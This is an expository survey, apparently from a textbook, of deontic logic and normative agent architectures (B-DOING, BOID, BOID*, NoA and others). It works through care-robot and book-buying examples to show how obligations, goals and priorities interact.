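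Like most BDI logicians, Dignum and colleagues keep axiom K for goals despite its problems. A program can avoid the worst of these by storing a list of adopted goals and treating the expected consequences of those goals as beliefs.

Obligations have a version of the same problem. In the *Good Samaritan paradox*, Jones ought to help Smith, who has been robbed. If this is written as "it is obligatory that Smith has been robbed and Jones helps him", then SDL implies that Smith ought to have been robbed. The usual repair is to make the robbery a condition of the obligation, as in "if Smith has been robbed, Jones ought to help him". For the care robot, the fall would likewise be the condition for a report. If the fall were part of the obligation, the robot would record a violation every evening that nobody fell.

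### Obligations with a creditor and an enforcer

The operator O, as defined earlier, does not show whom an agent owes an obligation to. Dignum and colleagues add this information:

- N_x(p|q) means that it is a norm of society or organisation x that p should hold when q holds.
- O_{a,b}^x(p|q) means that when q holds, agent a is obliged to agent b that p should hold, and x is responsible for enforcing the penalty.

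An obligation of this second kind is a *directed obligation*. For example, let a be the care robot, b a resident, x the care home, q "the doctor has prescribed a medicine" and p "the resident has the medicine by 20:00". If the robot is late, the formula shows that it has let down the resident and that the care home should respond. In the book example, the law enforces the debt to Amazon, but only the other traders' opinion enforces the debt to eBay.

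The subscripts also determine which conflicts are possible. An agent can't owe it to Bill both to bring about p and to prevent it, but it can owe p to Bill and not-p to Chris, just as desires can conflict when they belong to separate contexts. A set of obligations can therefore contain contradictions that a set of goals cannot, which is one reason a program can't copy every obligation into its list of goals.

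Both formulas get their meaning from a ranking of possible worlds. For norms, the ranking is by *social worth*, which includes the benefit to members and the group's cohesion. Dignum and colleagues give the example of a school working bee, where parents do jobs for the school. It takes each parent some time, but it helps the school and brings the parents together, and a gift of money would do less for cohesion. For obligations, the ranking is by the cost of the punishment that a would suffer in its relation to b and x. In both cases, p is required given q if no world with q but without p ranks above a world with both, and if p holds in all the highest-ranked worlds where q holds.

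Ranking worlds by punishment removes unenforced obligations from the model. If the care home never penalises its robot for anything, all worlds have the same cost of punishment, so all the worlds with a fall in them rank equally high, including those where the robot reports nothing. The second condition then fails, and the model contains no obligation to report the fall. But a promise is still binding when nobody will punish you for breaking it. To keep unenforced obligations in the model, a designer has to read "cost of punishment" as something like "seriousness of the wrong". The designer needs that reading anyway if the robot pays no fines.

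The notation can also combine all three notions in one formula. Dignum and colleagues write the norm about keeping commitments as N_com(G(φ) | O_{a,eBay}^com(φ)), where "com" labels the body behind both the norm and the obligation. Under this norm, an agent obliged to eBay to bring about φ should have φ as a goal. The formula would be pointless if having an obligation already meant having the goal.

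### Three cases where they come apart

A robot can have an obligation that it never adopts as a goal. For example, a resident falls and a care robot's microphone picks it up, but a programming error stops the robot from adding a response to its list of goals. The robot continues its round and achieves every goal it has, but after two minutes it has violated its obligation to respond to the fall. An engineer who checked the robot only against its own goals would miss the violation.

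The robot tries to keep its battery above 20%, although no rule of the care home requires this. If the charge falls to 15%, the robot has failed to meet its goal but has wronged nobody. The low charge may later cause a violation, for instance if the robot stops halfway to a resident with her medicine, but the violation is delivering the medicine late.

A goal can remain after its obligation lapses. At 19:50 a doctor cancels the prescription. The obligation to deliver the medicine ends then, but the goal is a separate entry in the program and stays until something removes it. A blindly committed robot will deliver a drug that the resident should no longer take. If the robot had also adopted the goal of visiting her every evening because she enjoys company, that goal could reasonably remain after the cancellation. The program can treat the two goals differently only if it has stored the reason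 for each.

### Defining obligation through violation

Despite such cases, several logicians have tried to define obligation in terms of something else. A successful definition would help programmers, since a planner built for goals could then handle obligations without extra mechanisms.

The oldest attempt starts from a suggestion by Herbert Bohnert, who read the command "do a" as short for "either you will do a, or else s", where s is something unpleasant. Alan Ross Anderson turned this into a definition of obligation in the 1950s. His argument has three steps:

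1. Obligations can be violated, and a violation always brings about a bad state s.
2. If the absence of p necessarily brings about s, then p is required.
3. So "it is obligatory that p" just means "necessarily, if not p, then s".

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls a symbol like s a "deontic constant", because everything else in the definition is ordinary logic of necessity. Axiom D follows from the assumption that s is avoidable. If p and not-p were both obligatory, s would follow whether or not p was true, so s would be unavoidable.

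The difficulty is what s stands for. If it is an actual punishment, the first step is false, because violations can go unpunished. For example, nobody may ever learn of a fall that the robot failed to report. If s only means that a violation has occurred, the first step is trivially true, but understanding s already requires understanding obligation. The definition then just records violations, like a flag that a program sets whenever a rule is broken. Since Anderson uses only one s for all obligations, it also does not show whom the agent has wronged.

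In *A different approach to deontic logic*, Meyer (1988) applied Anderson's idea to actions. An action is forbidden if performing it leads to a state of "trouble", and obligation and permission are defined in terms of prohibition in the usual way. This suits robots, which choose among actions, but most actions can be performed in more than one way. *Alternative Reductions for Dynamic Deontic Logics* therefore distinguishes two versions of the definition. In the first, an action is forbidden if *every* way of performing it leads to a violation, and in the second, if *at least one* way does. The paper argues that both versions produce implausible theorems.

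Under the "every" version, giving a resident a drug is permitted as long as some dose is safe, so a program that checks only the general action will let an overdose through. An action the robot cannot perform, such as climbing stairs on wheels, is also forbidden under this version, because no way of performing it avoids a violation. Under the "at least one" version, driving down the corridor is forbidden, because one way of doing it is to hit someone.

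Neither Anderson nor Meyer reduces obligation to a goal. Under their definitions, an agent without the goal of avoiding violations would still have obligations. Reducing obligation to a goal requires the further premise that the agent has this goal.

### Obligation as the best way to satisfy goals

Kowalski and Satoh, in *Obligation as Optimal Goal Satisfaction*, do bring in goals directly. Their framework has four parts: a logic program representing the agent's beliefs, a set of sentences called goals, a list of assumptions the agent may add (including its possible actions), and an ordering of the results from worse to better. The agent's task is to add assumptions until all the goals are true, and to do so in a way that no other way beats. Each complete result is a *model*, a list of what is true in it. The argument runs as follows:

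1. Any requirement can be written as a goal, whether it is a personal aim, a social aim, the dictate of an authority or a physical constraint.
2. If an agent can violate the requirement that p, the goal is "p or s", where s is a less desirable alternative such as a sanction.
3. A separate ordering ranks models with p above models with s.
4. So p is obligatory if p is true in all the best models of the goals.

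A robot can satisfy the goal "the robot reports the fall, or it receives a reprimand" with a report, a reprimand or both. If models without a reprimand are better, the best model is the one with only the report, so the report is obligatory. The alternative, here the reprimand, is specific to the rule, unlike Anderson's s. In Kowalski and Satoh's library example, a borrower either doesn't keep a book past its return date or becomes liable to a fine. A requirement that nobody can violate needs no alternative.

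Kowalski and Satoh address older puzzles by distinguishing between *satisfying* goals and working out what *follows* from them. In Ross's paradox, an obligation to mail a letter implies an obligation to mail it or burn it, so burning it seems to comply. In their framework the implication holds, but the letter is not burned in any best model, so an agent that burned it would not have done what the task required. Their answer to the Good Samaritan paradox is less convincing. Once the program contains the fact that Smith has been robbed, the robbery is true in every best model and therefore obligatory by their definition. They admit that this is unintuitive, but reply that the agent doesn't have to bring about what is already true.

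They also consider Sartre's example of a young man in occupied France who ought to join the Resistance and ought to stay with his aged mother. He cannot do both, and failing either obligation carries a sanction. Neither choice is better than the other, so "he joins or he stays" is true in all the best models, but neither obligation follows separately. Each of these models contains one sanction, for the obligation he fails to meet.

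### Obligation as expected value

Kowalski and Satoh's ordering does not involve probabilities. Cignarale (2026), in *From Actions to Obligations*, adds uncertainty by giving each possible world a number for how morally or practically desirable it is. An action's expected deontic value is the average of these numbers over the worlds the agent considers possible after the action. The agent ought to perform an action, given a condition, if the condition holds after the action and no available alternative has a higher expected value.

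The standard test is the miners' puzzle. Ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, and nobody knows which. Floodwater is coming, and there are only enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten and blocking the wrong one saves none, for an average of five survivors. Blocking neither saves nine for certain, so Cignarale's logic makes that obligatory. If only worlds in which all ten survive counted as ideal, SDL would make it obligatory to block one of the shafts, which is bad advice because it could kill all ten.

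On this account, obligations vary with information. In Cignarale's hospital example, Alice must choose between two drugs. The first almost always works unless the patient is allergic to it, in which case it does nothing. The second works 40% of the time. Alice does not know whether the patient is allergic and gives both possibilities equal weight, so the first drug scores 50 and the second 40, and she ought to give the first. Her colleague Bethany knows the patient is allergic, so on her information the first drug scores 0 and the second 40.

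The account does not allow for optional actions. Some action always has the highest value, so the agent always has at least one obligation. If two corridors are equally good routes to the dispensary, the robot ought to take the left one and also ought to take the right one, whereas most people would say that it may take either. Cignarale accepts that several obligations can hold at once and leaves resolving them to later work. The account also does not represent whom an obligation is owed to. If the robot delivers the medicine late, the value of the outcome falls, but the lower value does not show that a particular resident had a claim to the medicine.

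### Goals from one ordering of outcomes

In *The rationale behind the concept of goal*, Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2016) derive desires, goals and intentions from a single ordering of acceptable outcomes, but keep obligations separate.

In their example, Alice is planning her Saturday afternoon. Her first choice is to visit John, her second is to visit her parents, and her third is to watch a film at home. All three outcomes are *desires*, and the first is her *goal*. An *intention* is a desired outcome that also fits her beliefs, and a *social intention* is an intention that violates no norm. If Alice learns that John is away, visiting him remains her goal, but her intention is to visit her parents. If instead John is at home under a confinement order that bans visitors, she believes she can visit him, but the law forbids it. If Alice is a social agent, meaning that she does not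 knowingly commit herself to anything forbidden, she then visits her parents.

Their "goal" is closer to a favourite than to a goal as the term is used here, because Alice can have it while believing she cannot achieve it. Their "intention" must pass the achievability test that other BDI theorists apply to goals.

Governatori and colleagues also write obligations as chains. A driver must not cause damage; if she does, she must pay compensation; if she fails to pay, she faces foreclosure. The notation is the same as for Alice's afternoon, but the steps mean different things. Alice does nothing wrong by moving down her list when an option is unavailable. The driver moves down hers only by violating the step before, so even after paying compensation, she has still caused damage she was obliged not to cause. A program that uses this notation must therefore distinguish the two kinds of chain.

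### An obligation the agent does not care about

The main objection to reducing obligations to an agent's goals is that people have obligations they don't care about. A rich borrower who likes a library book may happily keep it and pay the fine, but he is still obliged to return it.

Kowalski and Satoh's definition gives the wrong answer here if the goals and the ordering are the borrower's own. They say that the preferable alternative "depends on the agent and the circumstances". Suppose the borrower ranks keeping the book and paying above returning it. In all his best models he keeps the book, so by the definition he is *obliged* to keep it.

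Reductionists can reply that the goals and the ordering need not be the borrower's. Kowalski and Satoh explicitly allow goals dictated by an authority, and the library can supply the ordering too. Returning the book is then obligatory whatever the borrower thinks of fines. Cignarale's logic allows a similar defence because it assumes that all agents agree on how desirable each world is.

This reply succeeds, but it makes the borrower's obligation depend on the library's goals. Predicting whether he will return the book still requires representing his own goals separately. The reduction also turns some ordinary goals into obligations. If the care robot's goals include a charged battery, with no alternative, the battery is charged in every best model, so charging it is obligatory in the same sense as reporting a fall. A programmer could label each goal with its source to separate obligations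 from ordinary goals, but this would bring back the distinction the reduction was supposed to make unnecessary.

A designer could ignore the objection and put the care home's rules among the robot's goals from the start, so that it always "cares". The robot can then behave well, but it cannot represent an obligation that it has not adopted, and the engineer looking for the unreported fall needs that representation. Goranko (2020), in *How deontic logic ought to be*, gives a more general reason for caution. He argues that deontic reasoning combines sentences about propositions, norms and actions, which have different logical properties, and that mixing them in one formalism leads to unnatural or absurd conclusions.

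### From a belief about a norm to a goal

If an obligation is not already a goal, something has to connect the two. The Italian cognitive scientists Rosaria Conte and Cristiano Castelfranchi have argued since the early 1990s that the connection is a belief. Suppose a new robot arrives at the care home and a nurse mentions that staff knock before entering a bedroom. On their account, the robot reaches the goal of knocking in stages:

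1. It comes to believe that there is a norm requiring staff to knock.
2. It comes to believe that the norm applies to it, because it counts as staff.
3. It adopts knocking as a goal, for some reason of its own.

The first two stages give the robot a *normative belief*, the belief that it is obliged. This belief can be false, for example if the rule covers only human staff, and an agent can be obliged without believing that it is. The third stage gives the robot a *normative goal*, which it holds because of the belief and as long as the belief lasts. If the robot had adopted delivering the medicine as a normative goal, it would have dropped that goal when it learned that the prescription had been cancelled, and kept the evening visit.

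Like the borrower, an autonomous agent can believe that it has an obligation without adopting the goal of fulfilling it, so it needs a reason to adopt that goal. It might do so to avoid a penalty, because it shares the purpose of the norm, or because it has a general goal of complying with norms. An agent with any of these reasons knocks on the door when someone is watching, but one that only wants to avoid penalties has no reason to knock if it is sure that nobody will find out. A robot's designer chooses the reason, and architectures differ in how they turn the belief into a goal.

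A normative belief is also different from an observation about what others usually do. *Normal = Normative?* (Campennì, Andrighetto and colleagues, 2009) describes simulations in which some agents had a module for recognising norms. When a barrier suddenly prevented agents from moving between social settings, agents with the module could form new normative beliefs and so generate new norms, regardless of which actions were most common. This shows that a program can distinguish "everyone here does this" from "we are required to do this". It does not show that people work this way, because the researchers built the module in. A robot that could not make this distinction might see every nurse use the same lift and conclude that the stairs were forbidden.

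Castelfranchi (2013) traces the process beyond goals and intentions to routines, in which an agent complies out of habit. A robot with a routine doesn't have to deliberate at every door, but its compliance depends less on its normative belief. If the care home dropped the knocking rule because knocking woke the residents, the robot could learn of the change and still knock out of habit.

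## How obligations become goals

A robot that believes it ought to knock still needs a procedure to turn that belief into a goal, and the standard BDI cycle has no separate step for this. According to *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (2025), an agent in that cycle generates desires from its beliefs and current intentions, then adopts the realistic and achievable ones as intentions. A programmer could enter "knock before entering" as a desire, but the program could not then distinguish a duty from a preference when the two conflict.

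In two agent designs from the early 2000s, B-DOING and BOID, obligations are a separate input to deliberation and goals are the output. A B-DOING agent compares whole outcomes, while a BOID agent builds its goals by applying one rule at a time.

### Two stages in B-DOING

Dignum and colleagues named their B-DOING design after the initials of beliefs, desires, obligations, intentions, norms and goals. The agent first balances its desires, obligations and norms against one another. It then adopts as goals the outcomes that it believes are realistic and that are valuable and urgent enough. Next it looks for ways to achieve those goals, and the plans it commits to become its intentions. An obligation can affect the agent's plans only through a goal, so the agent never looks for a way to fulfil an obligation that it rejected while choosing goals.

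The agent usually has some goals already. If a new candidate goal conflicts with them, the agent can reject it or drop an old goal. The designer decides how much better the new goal must be to replace an old one. A care robot with a strong commitment to its medicine round would need a very good reason to turn back. Old goals can also become pointless, as when someone who wants to earn money wins the lottery.

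The balancing is the hard part. The book-buying agent owes $40 to Amazon, $35 to eBay and $28 to El Cheapo, and with a budget of $50 it can pay only one of them. Each kind of motivation favours a different seller:

- *Desires.* The agent wants to spend as little as possible, which favours El Cheapo. Even with Amazon's $10 cancellation fee, the total is only $38.
- *Obligations.* The agent ranks these by the penalty for breaking them. Amazon comes first, because it is the only seller that can charge a fee.
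- *Norms.* Public commitments take priority over private ones, which favours eBay, where other traders would see the default.

Dignum and colleagues would like a general method for merging the three rankings into one, but a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow stands in the way. Arrow proved it for groups of people with different preferences, and later work extended it to a single agent with several rankings. No method can always meet all of these conditions:

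- The separate rankings determine the combined one.
- If one ranking prefers an option and no other disagrees, the combined ranking prefers it too.
- The order of two options depends only on how the separate rankings order those two.
- No single ranking always decides the result.
- If any of the rankings can compare two options, so can the combined one.

The simplest solution is to drop the fourth condition and always give the same source priority. Dignum and colleagues call an agent *dutiful* if it puts obligations first, *social* if it puts norms first and *hedonistic* if it puts desires first. The dutiful agent pays Amazon, the social agent pays eBay and the hedonistic agent pays El Cheapo. These agents are easy to program, but they behave the same way no matter how small the benefit or how serious the harm.

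Putting all three rankings on one numerical scale would let a very strong desire outweigh a minor obligation. Dignum and colleagues object that the weights would be the same in every situation, even though $10 matters less to someone with a higher income and an obligation matters more when you know and trust the person you owe it to. This objection applies more to fixed weights than to numerical scales, since a designer could make the value of $10 depend on income.

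Their own suggestion is to choose between two options by majority, taking the one that at least two of the three sources prefer. If the choice is just between Amazon and eBay, the cancellation fee brings the total cost of paying eBay to $45, so desires and obligations both favour Amazon. If Amazon waives the fee, eBay is $5 cheaper, so desires and norms both favour eBay. The rule gives no answer when choosing among all three sellers, because no seller is the first choice of two sources.

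Dignum and colleagues defend each possible majority separately. For example, they argue that when desires and norms outvote an obligation, the harm falls mainly on the person owed the obligation. That may be an acceptable reason to cancel an order with a bookseller, but it's a poor reason to leave a resident on the floor, and counting votes ignores the difference in what is at stake.

The agent could instead predict the result of each choice and compare the resulting states. Paying El Cheapo, for example, gets the agent the lowest price, but also a fee to Amazon and a bad reputation at eBay. This takes more computation, and the agent still needs a way to score the states. In the story, the agent solves the problem by getting out of two of its commitments. A care robot due in two bedrooms at once could similarly ask a nurse to take one.

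### The BOID procedure

BOID stands for beliefs, obligations, intentions and desires. In *The BOID Architecture*, Broersen, Dastani and colleagues (2001) designed it for an agent that has more input than it can act on, and whose main problem is deciding which desires and obligations to follow. They argued that such an agent needs explicit obligations because autonomous agents can violate obligations, and must be able to drop some when they conflict. This was their reply to the objection that designers can simply build the ideal behaviour into the program.

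A BOID agent has a component for each of the four attitudes, and each component contains rules of the form "if a then b". A rule's meaning depends on its component. For a care robot, "if a resident has fallen, she is in pain" would be a belief rule and "if a resident has fallen, a nurse knows about it" would be an obligation rule. Intention rules record earlier decisions, such as "if it is 19:55, go to the dispensary". A rule with an empty condition always applies.

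Every rule also has a priority number. In the version that Dastani and van der Torre (2002), in *A Classification of Cognitive Agents*, describe, the highest number wins, whereas in the 2001 version the lowest did. The procedure is as follows:

1. Start with a set containing the agent's observations, which no rule can override.
2. Find every applicable rule. A rule "if a then b" is applicable if a follows from the set and neither b nor not-b does.
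3. Add b from the applicable rule with the highest priority. If several rules tie, make a separate copy of the set for each.
4. Go back to step 2 with each new set, and stop when no rule is applicable.

Each finished set, called an *extension*, contains everything the agent has accepted, including the goals that go to its planner. A rule cannot add anything that contradicts the set, so when two rules conflict, the one that fires first blocks the other.

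In BOID, an obligation becomes a goal when its condition holds and nothing of higher priority has ruled it out. On Conte and Castelfranchi's account, an agent also needs a reason of its own to adopt an obligation. BOID does not represent such reasons separately, so priority numbers alone determine which obligations become goals among those whose conditions hold.

### A trip to Washington

Dastani and van der Torre illustrate the procedure with an agent planning to attend a conference in Washington. They print these priorities:

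| Priority | Component | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Belief | If I go to Washington and take a cheap room, it will not be near the conference |
| 4 | Belief | If I go to Washington and stay near the conference, the room will not be cheap |
| 3 | Desire | If I go to Washington, stay near the conference |
| 2 | Obligation | If I go to Washington, take a cheap room |
| 1 | Intention | Go to Washington |

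With no observations, the set starts empty. Every rule except the intention has the trip as a condition, so the agent applies the intention first, despite its having the lowest priority. The desire and the obligation then both become applicable. The desire has the higher priority, so the agent adds staying near the conference. It next applies its belief about nearby rooms and adds that the room will not be cheap. This blocks the obligation, and the agent ends up in an expensive room near the conference.

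If the desire and the obligation swap numbers, the agent adds the cheap room first. It then concludes that the room will not be near the conference, which blocks the desire. Dastani and van der Torre treat the printed numbers as describing the agent that takes the cheap room, but their procedure gives that result only after the swap.

If the two rules have equal priority, the procedure copies the set and produces two extensions, one with a cheap room far from the conference and the other with an expensive room nearby.

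The example also shows why beliefs need high priorities. Suppose both belief rules had priority 0. The agent would add the nearby room and then the cheap room, and neither belief rule could apply, because each would contradict something already in the set. The agent would set out to find a room that its own beliefs rule out. Broersen and colleagues call this *wishful thinking*.

### Choosing between extensions

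When ties produce several extensions, another component selects one and passes it to the planner. If the planner cannot find a workable plan, it receives the next best extension. The selected extension also supplies the agent's prior intentions for the next round. Broersen and colleagues list several ways to select an extension, including at random, by size, or by overlap with the others. They acknowledge that all of these have drawbacks, but an agent has to choose one. If the Washington agent chose at random, it might or might not meet its obligation, depending on chance.

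The agent completes its extensions before selecting one because a choice can create new obligations. Broersen and colleagues take an example from an earlier paper by Dignum and others. Al has promised one task to Bob and another to Chris, and he cannot do both. A norm also requires him to tell Bob if he is not going to do Bob's task. Even if the task is trivial, people will think Al is unreliable if he says nothing. In BOID, the extension in which Al works for Chris also includes telling Bob, so Al can consider that conversation as well as the two tasks before deciding.

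### Agent types as orderings

The four components can conflict in fifteen ways: four within a single component, six between two components, four among three and one among all four. Broersen and colleagues give an everyday example of each. Their example of a conflict between an obligation and an intention is someone who ought to visit his mother-in-law at the weekend but already plans to attend a conference.

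A designer can rank the components instead of settling each kind of conflict separately. The four components can be ranked in 24 complete orders. An agent is *realistic* if its beliefs come first, as they do in six of these orders. Each order is written as a string of initials. BIOD, for example, means that beliefs override intentions, intentions override obligations and obligations override desires.

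A realistic agent is *social* if its obligations override its desires and *selfish* if its desires override its obligations. Under the 2002 definition, it is *stable* if its intentions override its desires. The 2001 definition also requires its intentions to override its obligations. The table applies these types to an invented case in which a care robot intends to deliver medicine, has an obligation to sit with a patient and has a desire to recharge, but can do only one of these at a time.

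| Order | Type | First choice | If that is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIOD | Social, stable | Deliver | Sit with the patient |
| BIDO | Selfish, stable | Deliver | Recharge |
| BOID | Social, stable by the 2002 definition only | Sit with the patient | Deliver |
| BODI | Social | Sit with the patient | Recharge |
| BDIO | Selfish | Recharge | Deliver |
| BDOI | Selfish | Recharge | Sit with the patient |

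Intentions have a special role in BOID because they make behaviour stable. For example, someone who intends to go to the cinema but ought to visit his mother goes to the cinema, unless something prompts him to reconsider. A social agent can therefore violate an obligation just because it made other plans first.

An order can also be partial. Dastani and van der Torre describe a man who ought to pay a debt, intends to go to a conference and wants a holiday, but can afford only one of the three. He pays the debt on one occasion and chooses the conference on another. He takes the holiday only after the conference is cancelled and his mother offers to pay what he owes. His intentions and obligations rank equally, and both rank above his desires. A friend in the same position tries to book a holiday first and settles for the conference when the travel agencies have sold out, which fits the order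 BDIO.

These types let a designer specify how an agent should behave in unforeseen situations. If a new obligation conflicts with an old desire, the type already determines which one takes priority.

### Grave and trivial obligations

Ranking whole components ignores differences in importance between obligations. Suppose the care robot intends to deliver medicine and has two obligations: to respond to falls and to put the lounge chairs back in place before supper. Under BIOD, the intention overrides both obligations, so the robot drives past a resident who has fallen. Under BOID, both obligations override the intention, so the robot tidies the lounge while a resident waits for her medicine. None of the six orders ranks the fall above the medicine and the medicine above the chairs.

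Dastani and van der Torre anticipate this problem. They accept that an agent may rank some of its obligations above some of its desires and others below, and they propose dividing the components into smaller ones. At the extreme, every rule has its own rank. The robot could give falls priority 3, the medicine 2 and the chairs 1, and the procedure would work as before.

This reply solves the example, but it gives up much of what made agent types attractive. Calling the robot "social" no longer predicts what it will do, and the designer has to compare each obligation with every intention it might conflict with. Each rule also has the same priority in every situation. A ten-minute delay may be harmless for a vitamin tablet but dangerous for insulin, so the designer has to split the medicine rule in two. Because the procedure only compares ranks, twenty minor obligations with priority 1 can never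 jointly outweigh one intention with priority 2.

Even sensible priorities can give a bad result, because the procedure considers only rules whose conditions already hold. Broersen (2020), in *How to make the BOID ethical (and other observations)*, a lecture on the architecture he had helped to design, gives this example for an agent of type BIOD:

- *Intention:* go to a party.
- *Obligation:* at a party, drink with your friends.
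- *Desire:* drive to any party you attend.
- *Intention:* stay off alcohol when driving.

The agent adds the party first. Its obligation to drink outranks its desire to drive, so it adds drinking and then driving. The condition of the last rule holds only once the agent has added driving, but drinking is already in the set and blocks the rule. The agent plans to drink and drive, although its intention not to do so outranks both the obligation and the desire.

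Broersen traces this to the lack of contrapositive reasoning. The agent cannot infer "if I drink, I don't drive" from "if I drive, I don't drink". A programmer could add the contrapositive as another intention, which would take effect as soon as drinking entered the set. But someone would have to notice that it was needed in each such case.

Broersen also asks why planning comes last, since there seems little point in letting a goal compete with others if the agent has no way to achieve it. Suppose the care robot has no arms, but its highest-ranking obligation is to lift a fallen resident, and this blocks its intention to fetch a nurse. The planner then receives a goal it cannot achieve. If every rule has a different priority, there is only one extension, so the planner has no alternative. Broersen suggests recording how much control the agent has over each proposition. A simpler precaution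 would be a belief rule that the robot cannot lift people, which would block the obligation because beliefs come first. However, this works only for inabilities the programmer has thought of.

BOID also has its own version of the side-effect problem, because an extension mixes goals with predictions. If an agent intends to go to the dentist and believes that this will hurt, its extension contains both the visit and the pain, which is just a belief about the future. Broersen then changes the example so that the agent only *wants* to go, to see the Tesla the dentist has bought. The extension is the same, but the agent has not decided to go, so it has no reason to expect pain. He proposes marking each proposition as either something that should match the world, like a belief, or something the world should match, like a desire, obligation or intention.

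Broersen, Dastani and van der Torre (2005), in *Beliefs, Obligations, Intentions, and Desires as Components in an Agent Architecture*, had already examined this problem in terms of the agent's components. In BOID, a component's output includes its input, so the desire component outputs the beliefs it receives along with the desires. Broersen and colleagues studied *input/output logics*, in which a component's output need not include its input. In such a logic, the belief that the dentist's visit will hurt can be input to the desire component without appearing in its output.

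### Whether a social agent is an ethical one

In BOID, "social" means only that obligations override desires. Whether a social agent behaves well depends on what its obligations are. If a care home programmed its robot to report every resident who complained about the food, a social robot would report them even if it also desired to protect their privacy, while a selfish robot with the same desire would not.

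Broersen says in his lecture that the moral source in a BOID agent lies in the obligation rules, and ultimately in the programmer who wrote them. He considers a rule such as "you need to help your neighbour" too specific to count as a true moral source, because a programmer would need a similar rule for every situation.

Alternatively, the agent could learn its rules from examples of human judgements. Broersen objects that this leads to moral relativism, presumably because the agent would adopt whatever morality its examples contained. Handwritten rules depend on the programmer's morality in much the same way, so the objection does not favour them over learned ones. Broersen suggests adding a component that contains general principles such as fairness, proportionality and tolerance, but he does not say how to formalise these principles or how they would generate obligations.

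He also raises David Hume's objection to deriving what ought to be from what is. A BOID agent goes from observations about the world to conclusions about what to do, but it does so using rules that are already about what ought to be, such as "if a resident has fallen, a nurse ought to know". Hume's objection would apply to a program that had only belief rules and still arrived at obligations. For BOID, it remains open what justifies the obligation rules, which is again the question about their source.

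Broersen also wonders whether designers can build agents for legal contexts but not for ethical ones. BOID seems better suited to legal contexts. A care home's regulations are a list of rules from an identifiable authority, sometimes with an explicit order of precedence. A robot that follows them in the right order complies with the regulations, but it cannot tell whether one of them is cruel.

### Purposes in BOID*

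Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts (2022) revised the BOID architecture into BOID*, in which an agent can represent why it ranks one obligation above another. Their main example is an agent that has promised to meet a friend for lunch and passes a drowning child on the way. In the original BOID, the rules would be "if you have promised, meet your friend" and "if a child is drowning, help". A programmer could give helping the higher priority, and the agent would help, but only the programmer would know the reason for the ranking.

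BOID* turns obligations and desires into "in order to" rules. For example, the agent ought to meet its friend in order not to break a promise, and it ought to help the child in order to save a life. Pandžić and colleagues call this *abduction*. The agent reasons from a result it aims for to an action that would bring it about, whereas abduction normally means reasoning from an observed result to a hypothesis that would explain it, such as seeing an animal fly and guessing that it is a bird.

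The agent handles the lunch in four steps:

1. *Generating goals.* It applies its belief rules and existing intentions to what it observes. Its earlier promise led to an intention to meet the friend, so its current goal is to go to lunch.
2. *Building chains.* From each basic purpose, it works back to actions and the conditions for them. One chain leads from keeping promises to meeting the friend, and another from saving a life to helping the child. It discards any chain that depends on something it firmly believes to be false.
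3. *Comparing purposes.* It ranks saving a life above keeping promises, so the chain that leads to helping wins.
4. *Revising intentions.* It adds the intention to help if a child is drowning, and reduces the priority of its intention to meet the friend to zero. The next time it generates goals, it can act on the new intention.

Obligations in BOID* thus become intentions before they become goals, whereas in B-DOING they become goals first. An existing intention also has no special protection while the agent deliberates, so the agent can no longer defeat an obligation just by making other plans first.

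The revision also deals with a form of wishful thinking. Suppose an agent wants decaffeinated coffee and believes that it can have some only if the café has it. If the program stores this belief as the ordinary rule "if I have decaf, decaf is available", the agent can conclude from wanting decaf that it is available. In BOID*, the agent has to check whether decaf is available. It forms the intention to have decaf if the café has it, and does nothing further until it finds out. Similarly, a care robot that needed to tell a nurse about a fall would not infer from that need that a nurse was at the desk.

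Ranking purposes handles the problem of the fall, the medicine and the chairs better. The designer can rank residents' safety above their routine treatment, and treatment above a tidy lounge. Each rule, including any added later, then takes the rank of the purpose it serves. This is close to the component of general principles that Broersen suggested in his lecture.

But the ranking is still fixed. If saving lives always comes before keeping promises, the agent will break an important promise to avoid a tiny risk to someone's life. Pandžić and colleagues plan to replace the priorities with *meta-rules*, under which obligations might outweigh desires in some situations but not others. They also describe agents that choose according to their values as autonomous, although in their example the ranking of those values is given. The programmer is still the source of the agent's morality, but ranks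 a few purposes instead of many rules. The researchers work out their examples by hand and leave building such an agent to future work.

Other architectures do more to recognise obligations. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) reviews several of them. In one, an agent's profile, which may be social, rebellious or opportunistic, guides its choice of goals through priority functions, much as an agent type does in BOID. Another, EMIL-A, is for agents that recognise new norms, form normative beliefs and goals from them, and plan how to comply. BOID's control loop includes a step for updating all four components, but Dastani and van der Torre left the method for later research. A robot built on EMIL-A might work out for itself that staff knock before entering, while the designer of a BOID robot would have to write the rule or add a way for the robot to learn it.

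## How prohibitions and permissions restrict plans

In BOID, a prohibition is an obligation rule with a "not" in its conclusion, and it is prioritized like any other rule. Other architectures use obligations to set goals and prohibitions to restrict the plans for reaching them. For example, the care robot makes a trip to a resident's room because it is obliged to deliver medicine, while the ban on entering closed bedrooms only limits how it makes the trip.

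Kollingbaum and Norman (2003) state this division most clearly in *NoA*. In their normative agent architecture, obligations motivate an agent to achieve a state or perform an action, prohibitions restrict its behaviour, and permissions allow it to pursue certain activities. They applied the architecture to automated business transactions, where the parties need to trust one another to carry out contracts correctly. Suppose a contract obliges a supplier to deliver by Friday, forbids it to give the customer's address to outside couriers and permits delivery in two instalments. The obligation gives the supplier's agent something to plan for, the prohibition rules out some plans, and the permission keeps a plan with two deliveries available.

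The idea behind NoA is clearer than its engineering. Meneguzzi, Rodrigues and colleagues, in *BDI Reasoning with Normative Considerations* (2015), object that it is described in diagrams and English text, with Java code defining what the constructs do. They found no reported tests and no proof that its procedures finish or give correct results.

### Adding plans and suppressing them

In *Norm-based behaviour modification in BDI agents* (2009), Felipe Meneguzzi and Michael Luck gave the division a simple mechanism. A BDI agent usually has a *plan library*, a stock of ready-made plans that each have a trigger, a condition and a series of steps. Meneguzzi and Luck's agent changes its own library as norms come and go:

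1. *Perceiving.* The agent receives norms the same way it receives other information about its surroundings, so they can change while it is running.
2. *Accepting.* It either accepts a norm or ignores it.
3. *Activating.* When an accepted obligation comes into force, the agent adds a plan for fulfilling it. When an accepted prohibition comes into force, the agent searches its library and suppresses the plans that would violate it.
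4. *Expiring.* These changes last only until the norm's expiry condition holds.

Suppose a manager tells the care robot to check on a resident with a fever and to stay out of the east corridor until the floor dries. The robot adds a plan for the check and drops any plans that use the corridor.

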